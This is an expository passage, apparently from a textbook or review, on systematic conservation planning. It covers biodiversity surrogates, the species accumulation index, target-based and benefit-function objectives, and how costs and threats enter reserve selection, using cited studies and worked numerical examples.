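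These mismatches do not occur everywhere. In *Hotspots in British Columbia*, Scudder (2004) found that richness hotspots for different groups coincided in the province, and suggested that its terrain might explain the contrast with Britain. *Distribution, congruence, and hotspots of higher plants in China* defined hotspots as the richest 5% of cells on each of the same three counts, and found that 40.8% of all hotspot cells belonged to all three sets. In South Africa, according to Reid, frog and bird hotspots had 72% of their possible overlap, but tortoise hotspots shared less than 10% with those of any other group.

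Scale accounts for some of this variation. Across a continent, most groups have more species towards the equator, so their maps look alike. Within a country, it matters more whether two groups need the same habitat, and dragonflies and liverworts often do not. Even when maps of total richness agree at a coarse scale, they can be a poor guide to where the species most likely to disappear live. *Global Patterns of Evolutionary Distinct and Globally Endangered Amphibians and Mammals* cites a finding by Grenyer and colleagues that the total richness of birds, mammals and amphibians matched well around the world, but the richness of their rare and threatened species did not. Its own maps of endangered species with few close living relatives showed little overlap between mammals and amphibians.

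Planners without full species lists sometimes count genera or families instead. These counts predict species richness very accurately. Reid reports that the number of genera explains 99% of the variation in bird species richness across North America and 96% of the variation in woody plant species richness across 35 forest reserves in Sri Lanka. But like a count of species, a count of genera doesn't show which species a place has. When Reid wrote, nobody had established whether counting genera also worked for narrow-range species.

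### Testing a surrogate on other species

Comparing hotspot maps tests a surrogate only indirectly, because two groups can have the most species in different places while the best sites for one still contain most species of the other. Planners mainly want to know what the chosen sites contain, so researchers select sites using only the surrogate, then count how many species of another well-mapped group those sites include. This is a held-out test because the species used for scoring play no part in the selection.

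The count needs two comparisons. Almost any large set of sites will include many common species, so researchers also select the same number of sites at random, many times over, and take the average. Then they choose sites using the maps of the held-out group itself, which gives the best result anyone could hope for. The species accumulation index combines the three numbers:

SAI = (S − R) / (O − R)

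The index is (S − R) / (O − R), where S is the number of held-out species in the sites chosen with the surrogate, R is the number in randomly chosen sites, and O is the number in the optimal sites. In an invented example, the surrogate's sites contain 70 species, random sites contain 50 and the optimal sites contain 90. The index is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5, so using the surrogate achieved half of the possible improvement over random choice. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. If the surrogate's sites contained only 45 species, the index would be −0.125, which means that choosing sites at random would have been better.

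An index of 0.5 means that the surrogate achieves half of the possible improvement over random choice, not that the reserves contain half the species. Suppose that in a different region random sites contain 85 species, the optimal sites 90 and the surrogate's sites 86. The index is only 0.2, although the surrogate's sites contain only four fewer species than the optimal sites. In the first example, the index was 0.5 but the shortfall was twenty species. A surrogate with a low index does the most harm where random choice would also do badly, so planners need the three counts as well as the index.

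Rodrigues and Brooks applied the index to 575 tests from 27 studies. Overall, surrogates did slightly better than chance. Other groups of species were substantially better surrogates than environmental data, and they worked better when both groups lived in the same realm (land, sea or fresh water). Sayer and colleagues give a median index of 0.12 for 464 earlier tests from 16 studies. In the first invented example, an index of 0.12 would mean including about 55 species, compared with 50 by chance and 90 at best.

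Surrogates also scored higher when researchers used extrapolated ranges instead of field records. This may be partly an artefact, because researchers often fill the gaps using the same climate and habitat maps for every group, which could make the groups' ranges look more alike than they are.

Rodrigues and Brooks concluded that planners could cautiously use well-known groups as surrogates for less-known ones, at least within the same realm. That is reasonable advice, but a surrogate can only be tested against a held-out group that somebody has mapped, and the groups for which planners most need surrogates, such as soil mites and fungi, rarely have been. A surrogate that scores well in one region may also score poorly in another. In *Effectiveness of Biodiversity Surrogates for Conservation Planning*, Grantham, Pressey and colleagues (2010) tried to explain why published tests conflict. They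 found that the results changed with the surrogate, the study area, the species used for scoring and the method of testing. Changing the method could even change which of two surrogates scored better.

Researchers also use the index to compare ways of ranking sites. *The role of rarity as a surrogate of marine fish species representation* (Albuquerque and Astudillo-Scalia, 2020) ranked the world's seas by species richness and by several measures of rarity. One of these, rarity-weighted richness, gives each species a value of 1 divided by the number of sites where it occurs, then adds up the values at each site. A site with 20 species that each occur in 100 places scores 0.2, while a site with a single species found nowhere else scores 1. For sharks and rays, choosing sites by richness gave index values of 0.35 to 0.51, and choosing by rarity gave 0.85 to 1. For bony fishes, richness gave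 0.43 to 0.78 and rarity gave 0.86 to 1.03.

A value above 1 should be impossible if O is really the optimum. Here O came from Zonation, a program that ranks areas step by step, run with a setting designed to retain large shares of narrow-range species' ranges rather than to include the most species. The researchers also used the same fish to choose the sites and to score them. Their result is good evidence that rarity is a better basis than richness for representing species already on the map, but not that mapped fish can stand in for unmapped animals.

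### Land animals as surrogates for freshwater life

International agencies have set many conservation priorities using tetrapods, most of which live on land. Sayer and colleagues tested whether threatened tetrapods could also be used to find the best places to conserve threatened freshwater animals. They divided the world's land into cells about 50 km across and ranked the cells in two ways, both based on the share of each species' range that a cell contains. The first ranking adds up the shares, which favours cells with many narrow-range species. The second uses only the largest share, which favours cells essential to a single species.

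The two strategies can rank the same cells differently. For example, one cell might contain 10% of the range of each of five species, and another 40% of the range of one species. The first cell ranks higher if the shares are added (0.5 against 0.4), but the second ranks higher if only the largest share counts (0.4 against 0.1).

Sayer and colleagues calculated the index from whole curves of how species accumulate as the protected area grows, instead of from the species count at a single area size.

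| Surrogate | Held-out group | Index, adding shares | Index, largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tetrapods | All freshwater animals assessed | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| All tetrapods | Fishes | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| All tetrapods | Crabs, crayfish and shrimps | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| All tetrapods | Dragonflies and damselflies | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mammals | All freshwater animals assessed | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Reptiles | All freshwater animals assessed | 0.56 | 0.37 |
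| Birds | All freshwater animals assessed | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Amphibians | All freshwater animals assessed | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Water stress or nitrogen | All freshwater animals assessed | Below 0 | Below 0 |

The scores for tetrapods are far above the earlier median and contradict the expectation that surrogates work badly across realms. They are high partly because over a quarter of threatened tetrapods depend directly on wetlands. Dragonflies do best, probably because many threatened dragonflies need forest as adults, as many threatened tetrapods do. Although many amphibians breed in water, they do worst when the ranking favours species with the smallest ranges. The frogs with the smallest ranges evidently tend to live in different places from the fishes with the smallest ranges.

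The grid is also coarse. A cell 50 km across can include a mountain forest with threatened frogs and, far downstream, a river with threatened fish. The test counts both as included, but a reserve in the forest might never touch the river. Sayer and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to broad regions and warn that ancient lakes, springs and cave systems often hold many threatened freshwater species and few tetrapods. They also expect that newly described species, which tend to be rare or local, would lower the scores.

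The negative scores for water stress (demand for water relative to supply) and nitrogen pollution matter because companies and governments have begun to set freshwater targets using measures like these. The test ranked cells from the highest stress or pollution to the lowest, and about half of the cells with data contained no threatened freshwater species. The scores are strong evidence against choosing sites for wildlife by picking the places with the most water stress or pollution. Using physical data to include an example of every kind of river rests on a different assumption, which this test did not examine.

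### Species in danger now and species in danger later

Threatened species are a natural choice of surrogate when the aim is to prevent loss, but official lists identify only species that are already threatened. In *Latent extinction risk and the future battlegrounds of mammal conservation*, Cardillo and colleagues (2006) looked for species with positive latent risk, meaning that they are less threatened today than their biology would suggest, usually because people have not yet changed their habitat. They mapped latent risk for nearly 4,000 mammal species and found concentrations in areas that most priority schemes left out, including the forests and tundra of northern North America.

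In *Land tenure contributions to protected area growth under alternative conservation targets*, Norris, Scheele and Cardillo (2025) compared the two kinds of species as a basis for new reserves in the tropical savannas of northern Australia. They first used a statistical model to predict extinction risk for 128 native mammals from traits such as body size, range size and age at first breeding, and from fire and the presence of foxes and cane toads. To calculate latent risk, they scored each species' official status and population trend on a ten-point scale and subtracted that score from the model's prediction. The Arnhem sheath-tailed bat had the highest latent risk, at 2.59 points. The spectacled flying-fox had the lowest, at −4.89, so it is already in much more danger than the model predicts.

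Norris and colleagues then used prioritizr to solve two minimum-set problems, one with targets only for 15 endangered or critically endangered mammals and the other with targets only for 13 mammals with high latent risk. With all types of land available, the plan for currently threatened species covered 89,001 square kilometres. The plan for species at latent risk covered 101,369 square kilometres, 14% more, and its estimated cost was 38% higher. It relied more on cattle country, and the areas where latent risk was highest were mostly outside existing reserves.

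The choice made little difference for the mammals as a whole. The plan for threatened species included an average of 54.2% of each of the 128 species' ranges, and the plan for latent risk included 54.9%. Norris and colleagues count this as better representation, but the second plan also used more land, which may explain the entire gain. The stronger reason to plan for latent risk is to act before species decline.

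The strength of that reason depends on the forecast's accuracy. The model explained about a third of the variation in threat status, so a high latent risk may reflect something the model left out. It left out feral cats, which are thought to be among the main threats to these mammals. Cats live almost everywhere in Australia, so their presence could not help the model distinguish one species from another. Norris and colleagues also suggest that, because scientists mostly monitor wildlife inside parks, a species living elsewhere may look safe only because nobody has noticed its decline. In that case, the species is already in danger and the official list is wrong.

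### Helping the surrogate

All the tests above check whether a surrogate predicts where other species live. Managers also act on surrogates, for example by restoring habitat for an umbrella species in the hope that others will benefit. Hunter, Westgate and colleagues (2016), in *Two roles for ecological surrogacy*, distinguish these uses. An indicator surrogate provides information about the rest of an ecosystem, while a management surrogate is something people act on to achieve a wider goal. They point out that a surrogate may be useful in one role and useless in the other.

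An invented case illustrates the difference. Surveyors visit forty woods and find that those with 4 pairs of owls have about 30 species of beetle that live in dead wood, while those with 12 pairs have about 70. The owls are an excellent indicator because they nest in hollow old trees and the beetles feed on the same trees' decaying timber. The managers of a young wood with 4 pairs then put up nest boxes to help the owls. Five years later, the wood has 12 pairs of owls and still has 30 species of beetle.

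The survey was sound. Old trees had supported both the owls and the beetles, but the boxes replaced old trees only for the owls. Estimates of beetle numbers based on owl numbers would now be badly wrong, so the managers also spoiled their indicator, much as Goodhart's law would predict. Protecting ageing trees instead could have increased both groups.

The freshwater study gives reason to expect similar failures in practice. Agriculture affects 74% of threatened tetrapods and logging affects 49%. For threatened freshwater animals, the most common threats are pollution (54%) and dams and water extraction (39%). A government that uses tetrapods to choose a region and then stops logging there may save the forest frogs while a dam upstream continues to block migrating fish. The index of 0.66 supports the choice of region, but not the assumption that the same action will help both groups.

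To test a management surrogate, managers need to carry out an intervention, count the species it was not designed to help, and compare the results with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Where that would take too long, planners can at least list the threats to each group and check whether the proposed action addresses them. Once they have maps of the other group, they can also include it in the plan directly. Sayer and colleagues cite evidence that planning for land and freshwater species together brings large gains for freshwater species with almost no loss to land species.

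## Turning the surrogate into an objective function

Once planners have mapped their features, they decide how much of each one a plan should include and how much credit a plan earns for including more or less. These decisions go into the objective function, the formula that scores every possible plan. Two teams with the same maps and budget can recommend different places if one counts species and the other adds up shares of species' ranges.

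### Including each species once

The simplest objective is a minimum-set problem, which asks for the fewest sites that include every species at least once. Its solutions use very little land, partly because they can include species in places where those species barely survive. *Complementary representation and zones of ecological transition* (Gaston, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2001) explains the effect with five hypothetical species spread along a row of five sites. A plan needs both site 2 and site 4 to include every species in the core of its range. But all five species also occur at site 3, where two communities meet, so a plan that only has to include each species once needs only that site. Species at site 3 are near the edge of their range, where populations tend to be sparser and more likely to die out.

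To find out whether real solutions behave this way, Gaston and colleagues used an atlas of 651 bird species in 1,858 grid cells across South Africa and Lesotho. Nineteen cells were enough to include every species. Many different sets of 19 would do, so the researchers drew 30 of them at random. They then measured in five ways how far each cell lay in a transition zone:

- whether a vegetation type ended there
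- how evenly different biomes (broad habitats such as grassland or desert) shared the cell
- how many vegetation types it contained
- how much its birds differed from those in neighbouring cells
- what share of the bird species in and around it were at the edge of their range

On four of the measures, the average for each of the 30 sets fell within the top 5% of averages from 10,000 random sets of 19 cells. The mix of biomes showed the same pattern, though less strongly. On average, 21% of the species appeared in the chosen sets only at the edge of their range. That same year, Miguel Araújo and Paul Williams reported a similar bias towards marginal populations in Europe.

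The search for efficiency may not explain all of this. A species that lives in three or four cells may have no range interior to protect. The random sets also did not have to include every species. *Spatial congruence between ecotones and range restricted species* found that South Africa's narrow-range birds and frogs concentrate near transitions between vegetation types, so any plan that does include those species has to select cells near those transitions.

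An edge population is not always a poor choice. Gaston and colleagues cite work by Rob Channell and Mark Lomolino, who found that many endangered species survived at the edges of their former ranges after disappearing from the centre. Gaston and colleagues object to a method that routinely picks edges when nobody has decided that it should. They also mention an earlier study of southern Africa's tortoises and terrapins, in which seven of the eight sites in a minimum set were inadequate for the species they were chosen for.

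Suppose site D lies in a transition zone and holds six species, each with a 0.2 chance of persisting there. Sites E and F lie in the core of the species' ranges, and each holds a different three of the six, all with a 0.9 chance of persisting. The three sites cost the same, and species disappear from any site left unprotected. The minimum set is D alone, because it includes all six species, but the expected number of survivors is only 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. Protecting E and F costs twice as much and gives 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Even E alone gives 2.7, more than D for the same cost, although it leaves out half the species. The objective depends only on whether a species is present, so a 0.2 chance of persisting counts as much as a 0.9 chance.

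### Which species were still there years later

Researchers can test a selection method by choosing sites from an old survey and checking which species a later survey found there. *Using presence-absence data to establish reserve selection procedures* (Rodrigues, Gaston and Gregory, 2000) reports three such tests of minimum sets. Margules, Nicholls and Usher had published the first in 1994, using plants on English limestone pavements. After 11 years, 36% of the species had disappeared from the chosen sites. The loss was 16% of plant species over 63 years in a set of Finnish lakes, and an average of 8% of species over ten years in British bird plots.

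Margules and colleagues called the changes on the pavements "apparent" turnover. Surveyors can overlook small plants, so some species may have been present in both surveys but recorded in only one. But *Large changes in vegetation composition seen over the last 50 years* (2024) documents substantial change on British limestone pavements, which suggests that at least part of the loss was real.

*Robustness of reserve selection procedures under temporal species turnover* (Rodrigues, Gregory and Gaston, 2000) used a national census of breeding bird territories on farmland and in woods. For each of eight ten-year intervals, the study selected sites using the first year's records and checked them against the last year's. The minimum set always used the least land, but it always lost more species than the four alternatives tested, which planners could have used instead.

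The losses between 1981 and 1991 explain why. Birds were much less likely to disappear from sites where they had many territories, and species found at many sites disappeared from a smaller share of them. The share of species that disappeared from a site did not depend on how many it had, which is another reason not to choose sites by species richness. Plans that represented each species at the site where it had the most territories lost few species, but they usually needed the most land because sites with many territories tend to be large. Plans that used the site with the highest density of territories usually lost few species too, and generally needed less land.

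Planners rarely have counts of territories, so the same team also tested methods that need only records of presence. Requiring two sites per species instead of one cut the losses by more than half in every interval, but on average took more than twice the area. A method based on permanence rates did even better. A species' permanence rate at a site is the fraction of surveys in the preceding years that recorded it there. Rodrigues and colleagues required each plan to include, for every species, a site where its rate was highest. Those plans lost no species in any of six ten-year intervals and used less land than plans with two sites per species, so monitoring, though it costs money, would have saved some of the cost of buying land.

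The census plots averaged about 47 hectares, whereas Britain's special protection areas for birds averaged about 6,020, and species disappear faster from small sites. The 8% is therefore not a forecast for real reserves. The ranking of the methods is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it depends on the fact that small populations generally die out more often than large ones.

### The same percentage for everything

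Most plans now target a share of each feature, such as 30% of every species' range. In the bird census, this worked less reliably than targeting one site, although it sounds more cautious. In four of the six intervals, Rodrigues and colleagues found cases where raising the percentage produced a plan that covered more land and lost more species.

They suggest that the cause was how each kind of target divides land between rare and common species. A target of three sites per species covers every site of a species that has three or fewer, and a smaller share of the sites the more widespread a species is. A target of 30% requires a lot of land for a widespread species but only one site for a very rare one. When planners raise the percentage, most of the added sites serve common species. The new plan may also drop a site that held a second population of a rare bird, because one population still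 meets that bird's target.

Suppose one species lives in 1,000 planning units and another in 30, and each needs about 25 units to survive. A plan can meet a 30% target for both by securing 300 units for the widespread species, 12 times what it needs, and nine for the rare species, which then dies out if people clear the rest.

Marxan is a widely used program for finding low-cost conservation plans that meet targets. *Strengths and complementarity of systematic conservation planning and Key Biodiversity Area approaches* (Plumptre, Hayes and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 200 papers that applied it to real data. More than 75% of the studies used uniform percentage targets. Plumptre and colleagues conclude that targets are often poorly chosen, since uniform ones favour the species and ecosystems that probably need the least help.

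Marxan Solutions' *Targets and target setting* suggests other ways for Marxan users to set targets, drawing on expert judgement, official threat status, historical declines and legal duties. It warns that a legal requirement may not match what a species needs, and recommends solving the problem once with each set of targets and comparing the maps. It also allows planners to lower their targets when the program selects an impractically large area. Lowering them may be unavoidable, but meeting all the targets then shows only that the planners settled on ones they could meet.

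A common remedy for uniform targets is to give narrow-range species higher percentages. Cavalcante, Kujala and colleagues, in *Evaluating trade-offs between species targets and average coverage in spatial conservation planning*, used a sliding scale that runs from 95% for the species with the smallest range to 20% for the one with the largest:

target = 95% − 75% × log(range ÷ smallest range) / log(largest range ÷ smallest range)

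If the smallest range in a region is 10 planning units and the largest is 100,000, a species with 1,000 units is halfway along the logarithmic scale, so its target is 57.5%. The scale sets higher targets for species with less range to lose, but meeting them can require a lot of land. When Cavalcante and colleagues tried steeper versions, such as one that fell from 100% to 10%, the cheapest plan for some of their datasets was to protect the entire region.

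Plumptre and colleagues also recommend using Key Biodiversity Areas, sites that meet published criteria for global importance. A site can qualify, for example, by holding at least 1% of the world population of a species that the international Red List classes as vulnerable. Planners in Uganda put all of these sites into their plan first and then used complementarity to find what was missing. The argument for starting with these sites is that local lists can omit globally important species. Uganda's list of priority species included the impala, which is declining there but is not at risk worldwide. Plumptre works for the secretariat that runs the Key Biodiversity Area programme, but the finding about uniform percentages does not depend on the programme's merits.

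### The case against targets and the reply

Targets also determine how much credit a plan gets for each additional hectare. A minimum-set problem accepts only plans that meet every target, so if the target for a forest type is 30%, a plan that protects 29% of it is rejected just like a plan that protects none. Protecting more than 30% earns no extra credit.

*Hitting the target and missing the point*, by Carwardine, Klein and colleagues, sets out six complaints that ecologists had made about targets by 2009 and defends the approach against most of them. The most serious was that a target encourages people to destroy whatever it doesn't cover. If the goal is 30% of a woodland, developers can present the other 70% as surplus. Carwardine and colleagues reply that a target is a minimum for reserves and implies nothing about other areas, whose fate depends on clearing laws, fishing quotas and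 farming practice. They think people confuse targets with official categories of threatened ecosystem. Australia, for instance, gives extra protection to ecosystems with less than 10% or 30% of their extent left, and critics say this fails to protect the others.

This reply deals with how people interpret a target, but the optimizer has the same problem. Carwardine and colleagues themselves explain that target-based objectives assign no value to anything beyond the target. The algorithm therefore treats the other 70% of the woodland as surplus, and it will give up an outstanding part of it to save a small amount of money. Planners can prevent that by checking the map or changing the objective.

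Critics also complained that plans based on targets would protect too little to keep species alive. Carwardine and colleagues concede that the common targets of 10% to 30% of each vegetation type are not scientifically valid. Governments and conservation bodies adopted them to share protection fairly among ecosystems, including ecosystems that farmers and loggers wanted. Planners can instead base targets on a species' rarity, life history and exposure to threats, if they have the data. Some species are still declining because of habitat lost long ago, so even protecting 100% of every known feature would not guarantee survival.

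The remaining complaints were that targets miss important places, can be unachievable, do not suit intact landscapes, and cannot handle complications such as climate change. Carwardine and colleagues answer that experts should review the software's proposals, that an ambitious target can guide purchases over many years, and that newer methods handle many of the complications, though rather simply. As for intact landscapes, Australia used targets to rezone the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, where areas closed to fishing now contain at least 20% of every marine habitat.

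Their main argument for targets is that officials can understand them, negotiate over them and know when they have met them. Some critics had proposed general principles instead, such as requiring planners to protect the viability of every native species' population. Few ecologists would object to that principle, but nobody could work out from it which land to buy.

### Giving credit for every hectare

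The main alternative to a target is a benefit function, a curve that gives the value of each further amount of a feature protected. The planner adds up the values for all the features and looks for the plan with the highest total that the budget allows:

maximise Σⱼ wⱼ f(pⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the share of feature j that the plan protects, wⱼ is the feature's weight, and f is the curve. Carwardine and colleagues compare five shapes, two of which represent targets. The values below are invented and come from simple formulas with the same general shapes.

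| Curve | Value at 15% protected | Value at 30% protected | Value at 60% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing at a 30% target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising steadily to a 30% target, then flat | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight line | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Diminishing returns, √p | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| S-shaped, p³ / (p³ + 0.3³) | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The shape of the curve determines whether a plan spreads protection or concentrates it. Suppose planners can protect 30% of one forest type or 15% each of two, at the same cost. With the straight line, both plans score 0.30, so a trivial difference in price could determine the choice. With diminishing returns, splitting the protection scores 0.77 and concentrating it scores 0.55. With the S-shaped curve, splitting scores only 0.22 and concentrating scores 0.50. If the budget doubles, the S-shaped curve gives 1.00 for protecting 30% of each type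 and 0.89 for protecting 60% of one, so splitting becomes the better plan.

An S-shaped curve may suit an animal that needs a large area of habitat to survive. Planners more commonly assume diminishing returns, often borrowing the shape from the species–area curve. With z = 0.25, the first tenth of a habitat provides 0.56 of the total benefit and the second tenth adds only 0.11. But that curve describes how many species live in areas of different sizes, not how one species' prospects improve as planners protect more of its range. Replacing targets with a benefit function removes the sudden jump at 30%, but planners still have to assume how much is enough.

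Zonation, the best-known tool for planning without targets, ranks every cell in a region. It aims for good coverage of all features whichever top fraction of the ranking planners protect. Users can weight some features more heavily than others, and they can add targets.

### Adding or multiplying the chances of survival

The area protected is a proxy. *Systematic conservation planning for nature recovery* (Baker, Gaston and colleagues, 2025) points out that planners usually count something like the planning units a species occupies because population sizes are harder to estimate. Planners who can estimate each species' chance of survival can optimize that directly, but they still have to combine the chances into one score. Emily Nicholson and Hugh Possingham showed in 2006 that different ways of combining them can lead to quite different priorities.

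In a hypothetical example, a planner compares two plans for two species. Plan X gives one species a 0.9 chance of surviving the next century and the other a 0.3 chance. Plan Y gives each a 0.55 chance. X scores higher if the planner adds the chances (1.2 against 1.1), but Y scores higher if the planner multiplies them (0.30 against 0.27).

*The time horizon and its role in multiple species conservation planning* (Hartig and Drechsler, 2008) explains that the sum score is the expected number of surviving species and the product score is the probability that they all survive. The product equals that probability only if the species' fates are independent. If one drought could kill both, the true probability may be higher. Someone who chooses X accepts a serious risk to one species in return for more survivors on average, while someone who chooses Y wants the best chance of keeping both species.

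Hartig and Drechsler warn that multiplying survival probabilities can be dangerous when there isn't enough money to save every species, though it may sound like the more protective choice. In another invented case, spending the whole budget on one of two species gives it a 0.9 chance of survival and leaves the other with 0.01, while splitting the money gives each a 0.1 chance. The product is 0.009 for concentrating the money and 0.01 for splitting it, so a planner maximizing the product splits it and should expect 0.2 surviving species instead of 0.91. If one species is certain to die out under every plan, every product is zero and the objective cannot rank the plans.

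A less obvious weakness of adding the chances is that the best plan can depend on how far ahead the planner looks. If the yearly risk is constant, a species with a chance x of surviving one year has a chance xᵀ of surviving T years. The chances given for plans X and Y were for a century. The chances over 25 years are the fourth roots of those figures, or about 0.97 and 0.74 under X and 0.86 for each species under Y. The sums are then 1.71 for X and 1.72 for Y, which reverses the ranking. The product ranks Y first over any period.

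Hartig and Drechsler found the same pattern in a model that divides a budget between two species. When one species started in poor condition and the other in good condition, adding their chances of survival favoured the one in poor condition over short periods and the other over long periods. Multiplying the chances always favoured the species in poor condition. These results come from equations for two imaginary species that do not interact or share habitat, so they show that the length of time can matter, but not how often it does in practice. Hartig and Drechsler also considered a compromise that favours an even distribution by raising each chance to a power between 0 and 1 before adding. With a power of one quarter, the chances over a century give exactly the same sums as the 25-year calculation, so Y comes out ahead, even though preferring evenness and taking a shorter view are different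 value judgements.

### Targets and Zonation on the same maps

Cavalcante and colleagues measured how much the choice between targets and continuous benefits matters. They used prioritizr on five published datasets to find the smallest area that met targets of 10%, 20% or 30% for every species, and the smallest that met the sliding scale from 95% to 20%. They then ran Zonation on the same data, with equal weights and no targets, and cut off its ranking at the same area. For each species, they calculated coverage, the share of its mapped range or habitat inside the plan.

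| Dataset | Species | Mean coverage with 30% targets | Mean coverage with Zonation, same area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mammals, worldwide | 5,608 | 40% | 80% |
| Deep-water corals, worldwide | 586 | 52% | 88% |
| Boreal breeding birds | 96 | 32% | 48% |
| European trees | 67 | 34% | 43% |
| Butterflies of Borneo | 77 | 33% | 38% |

Zonation gave higher mean coverage in every dataset and at every target level. Across all species and levels, mean coverage was 71% with Zonation and 40% with targets. But about 87% of the species in that calculation are land mammals, so the near doubling largely reflects the results for mammals. For the butterflies, the gain was only 5 percentage points at the 30% level.

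A plan can also raise mean coverage with few cells by protecting narrow-range species. Protecting the only cell where a species lives raises that species' coverage from 0 to 100%, while protecting one cell of a species that lives in 1,000 raises it by 0.1 percentage points. Zonation did cover narrow-range species better, which probably explains why its advantage was largest in the worldwide datasets, where many species occupy a tiny fraction of the map. The result is still useful, because uniform percentages tend to leave those species with little more than the minimum.

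In the plans based on targets, however, every species reached its target. Zonation guarantees no minimum and can give up coverage of species that are difficult or expensive to include. In the mammal data, its coverage varied much more from species to species. A government using Zonation that had promised at least 30% coverage for every mammal might report an average of 80% and still break its promise for some of them.

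Neither outcome is surprising, since prioritizr had to meet the targets in the smallest possible area and Zonation is designed for high coverage across all species. Atte Moilanen, who created Zonation, co-authored the comparison. The comparison is useful mainly because it measures how much average coverage planners may give up for a guaranteed minimum. It did not test whether more species would survive under one plan than the other. Cavalcante and colleagues recommend that planners publish the coverage of every feature instead of only the percentage of targets met, which would let readers see both the average and the species with the least coverage.

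### Matching the form to the decision

Requiring one site per species quickly shows which species aren't in any existing reserve. When the requirement is used to plan new reserves, it needs an extra condition, such as a minimum density or a record of regular breeding at the chosen site. Otherwise, a site with a few stragglers meets the objective as well as one with a thriving population.

Targets suit planners who must prove they have met a legal minimum, or who have good evidence of how much habitat each species needs. Cavalcante and colleagues suggest that planners ask how confident they are in their targets before relying on them. A ranking based on continuous benefits is more useful when land comes up for sale unpredictably, because planners can look up how important any parcel is. It also gives them more flexibility when climate change is likely to move species out of their present ranges.

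If planners have believable estimates of each species' chance of survival, they should consider their budget as well as their values when deciding whether to add or multiply those chances. Multiplying makes sense when losing any species would be unacceptable and there is enough money to give every species a reasonable chance. When some losses are unavoidable, adding will usually save more species, but planners should check whether a longer or shorter time period would change the answer.

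Planners can also combine a guarantee with continuous credit. They set a low minimum for each feature, based on law or on the best estimate of what the species needs, and then maximize benefits above it:

maximise Σⱼ wⱼ f(pⱼ)

subject to pⱼ ≥ mⱼ for every feature j, within the budget,

where mⱼ is the minimum share of feature j. No species can then fall below its minimum to improve the average, and the plan still earns credit for protecting more than the minimum. The minimums need to be modest, because each one rules out some plans that would have scored higher overall.

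## Putting costs and threats into the objective

A conservation budget can protect much more land in some places than in others. Planners who minimize the number of sites or the total area ignore this and treat a hectare of suburb as no more expensive than a hectare of desert. In 1997, a study of endangered species in the United States found that a few counties held many of them, and suggested concentrating conservation there. The counties included Los Angeles, San Diego, San Francisco and Honolulu, which have some of the most valuable land in the country.

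The economist Amy Ando and three colleagues added land prices to the problem the following year. Oregon State University, where one of them worked, announced that reserves could cover about 453 of 911 endangered species for 2% of the cost of covering them all. Part of that reduction comes from leaving out species that live only on expensive land, so the 2% does not measure how much planners save by considering prices. The cheapest plan moved reserves away from the centres of development.

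A charity with a fixed budget would waste money by ignoring land prices. But land in San Diego is expensive because people want to build on it, and building destroys habitat. If a species lives both there and in a remote county, the cheapest plan protects it in the remote county, where it may have been safe anyway.

### How the cheapest plan can save nothing

In an invented example, sites P and Q each hold half of a species' range. P costs 1 and faces no threat. Q costs 5 because farmers want it, and without protection they will clear 80% of its habitat. The planner sets a target of protecting 50% of the range and looks for the cheapest plan that meets it.

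The solver selects P, which meets the target at a cost of 1. Farmers then clear most of Q, and the species keeps 60% of its range, the same as it would have kept with no plan. Protecting Q would have saved the other 40%.

Both plans represent half the range, so the solver chooses between them on cost alone. Raising the target to 60% would make it select both sites at a cost of 6, although Q alone would save just as much habitat for 5. The solver and the map are both sound, but the objective has no term for threat, so the optimal plan is a residual reserve.

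### Cost as a sign of threat

Opportunity cost is the income or use that people give up when a government protects a place. Smallhorn-West and Pressey (2022), in *Why does conservation minimize opportunity costs?*, argue that it also indicates how much difference protection can make. Their argument rests on three premises:

1. Conservation helps nature only by changing what people do.
2. The activities that people give up, such as fishing and logging, are the ones that harm nature.
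3. Opportunity cost measures how much of those activities people give up.

If all three hold, a plan with a low opportunity cost stops little harmful activity and has little impact.

A reserve must change somebody's behaviour to make a difference, but the change may come later. The reserve might keep out ranchers or fishing boats that would otherwise have arrived in twenty years, and an opportunity cost based on today's income omits them. Smallhorn-West and Pressey object that relying on future threats lets present losses continue and leaves the sacrifice to later generations. Later governments may also cancel a reserve once somebody wants its resources, as Australia's government did in the 1950s.

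Income is less closely tied to harm. Suppose one fleet earns 5 by catching tuna on lines that never touch the seabed, while another earns 2 by dragging nets across coral. Closing the tuna ground costs more and may prevent less damage. Opportunity cost can also overstate what fishers lose, because fish and their larvae leave the reserve and restock the waters around it.

Some threats are beyond a reserve's control. If the main danger to a bay is fertilizer washing in from farms upstream, closing its valuable fishery would cost a lot and prevent little harm. A planner who used cost as a sign of threat would rank the bay highly for the wrong reason.

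The price of buying land is a different kind of cost. A high price may reflect demand from builders, which does signal a threat, but it may also reflect a fine view or fertile soil that the owner already farms. Smallhorn-West and Pressey cite one study that found no relationship between purchase costs and pressure on biodiversity, and another that found only a loose correlation. When the correlation is loose, a small payment can prevent a large loss in some places.

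The link seems to hold better where farming is the main threat. *Constraining Forest Certificate's Market to Improve Cost-Effectiveness of Biodiversity Conservation* simulated a market in São Paulo State, Brazil, in which landowners could meet a legal duty to keep forest by paying for forest elsewhere. When the simulation restricted new forest reserves to official conservation priority areas, only 16% of the land it selected was also selected under a looser rule. According to the study, this suggests that the priority areas had higher opportunity costs, which is unsurprising because the most threatened nature tends to lie where farmland is most productive.

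Smallhorn-West and Pressey even suggest that planners should maximize what people give up. Taken literally, this would replace one bad proxy with another, since a planner could score well by closing a profitable business that harms nothing. They acknowledge that the policy at its extreme would displace whole societies, and that people have other legitimate needs. Their more careful practical advice is to aim to avoid loss first, and then minimize costs as long as doing so does not also minimize impact.

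### Minimizing loss instead of maximizing representation

To follow that advice, planners can put the threat into the objective itself. For a single species and a fixed budget, a simple version is:

maximise Σᵢ hᵢdᵢeᵢxᵢ

subject to Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ ≤ B,

with each xᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

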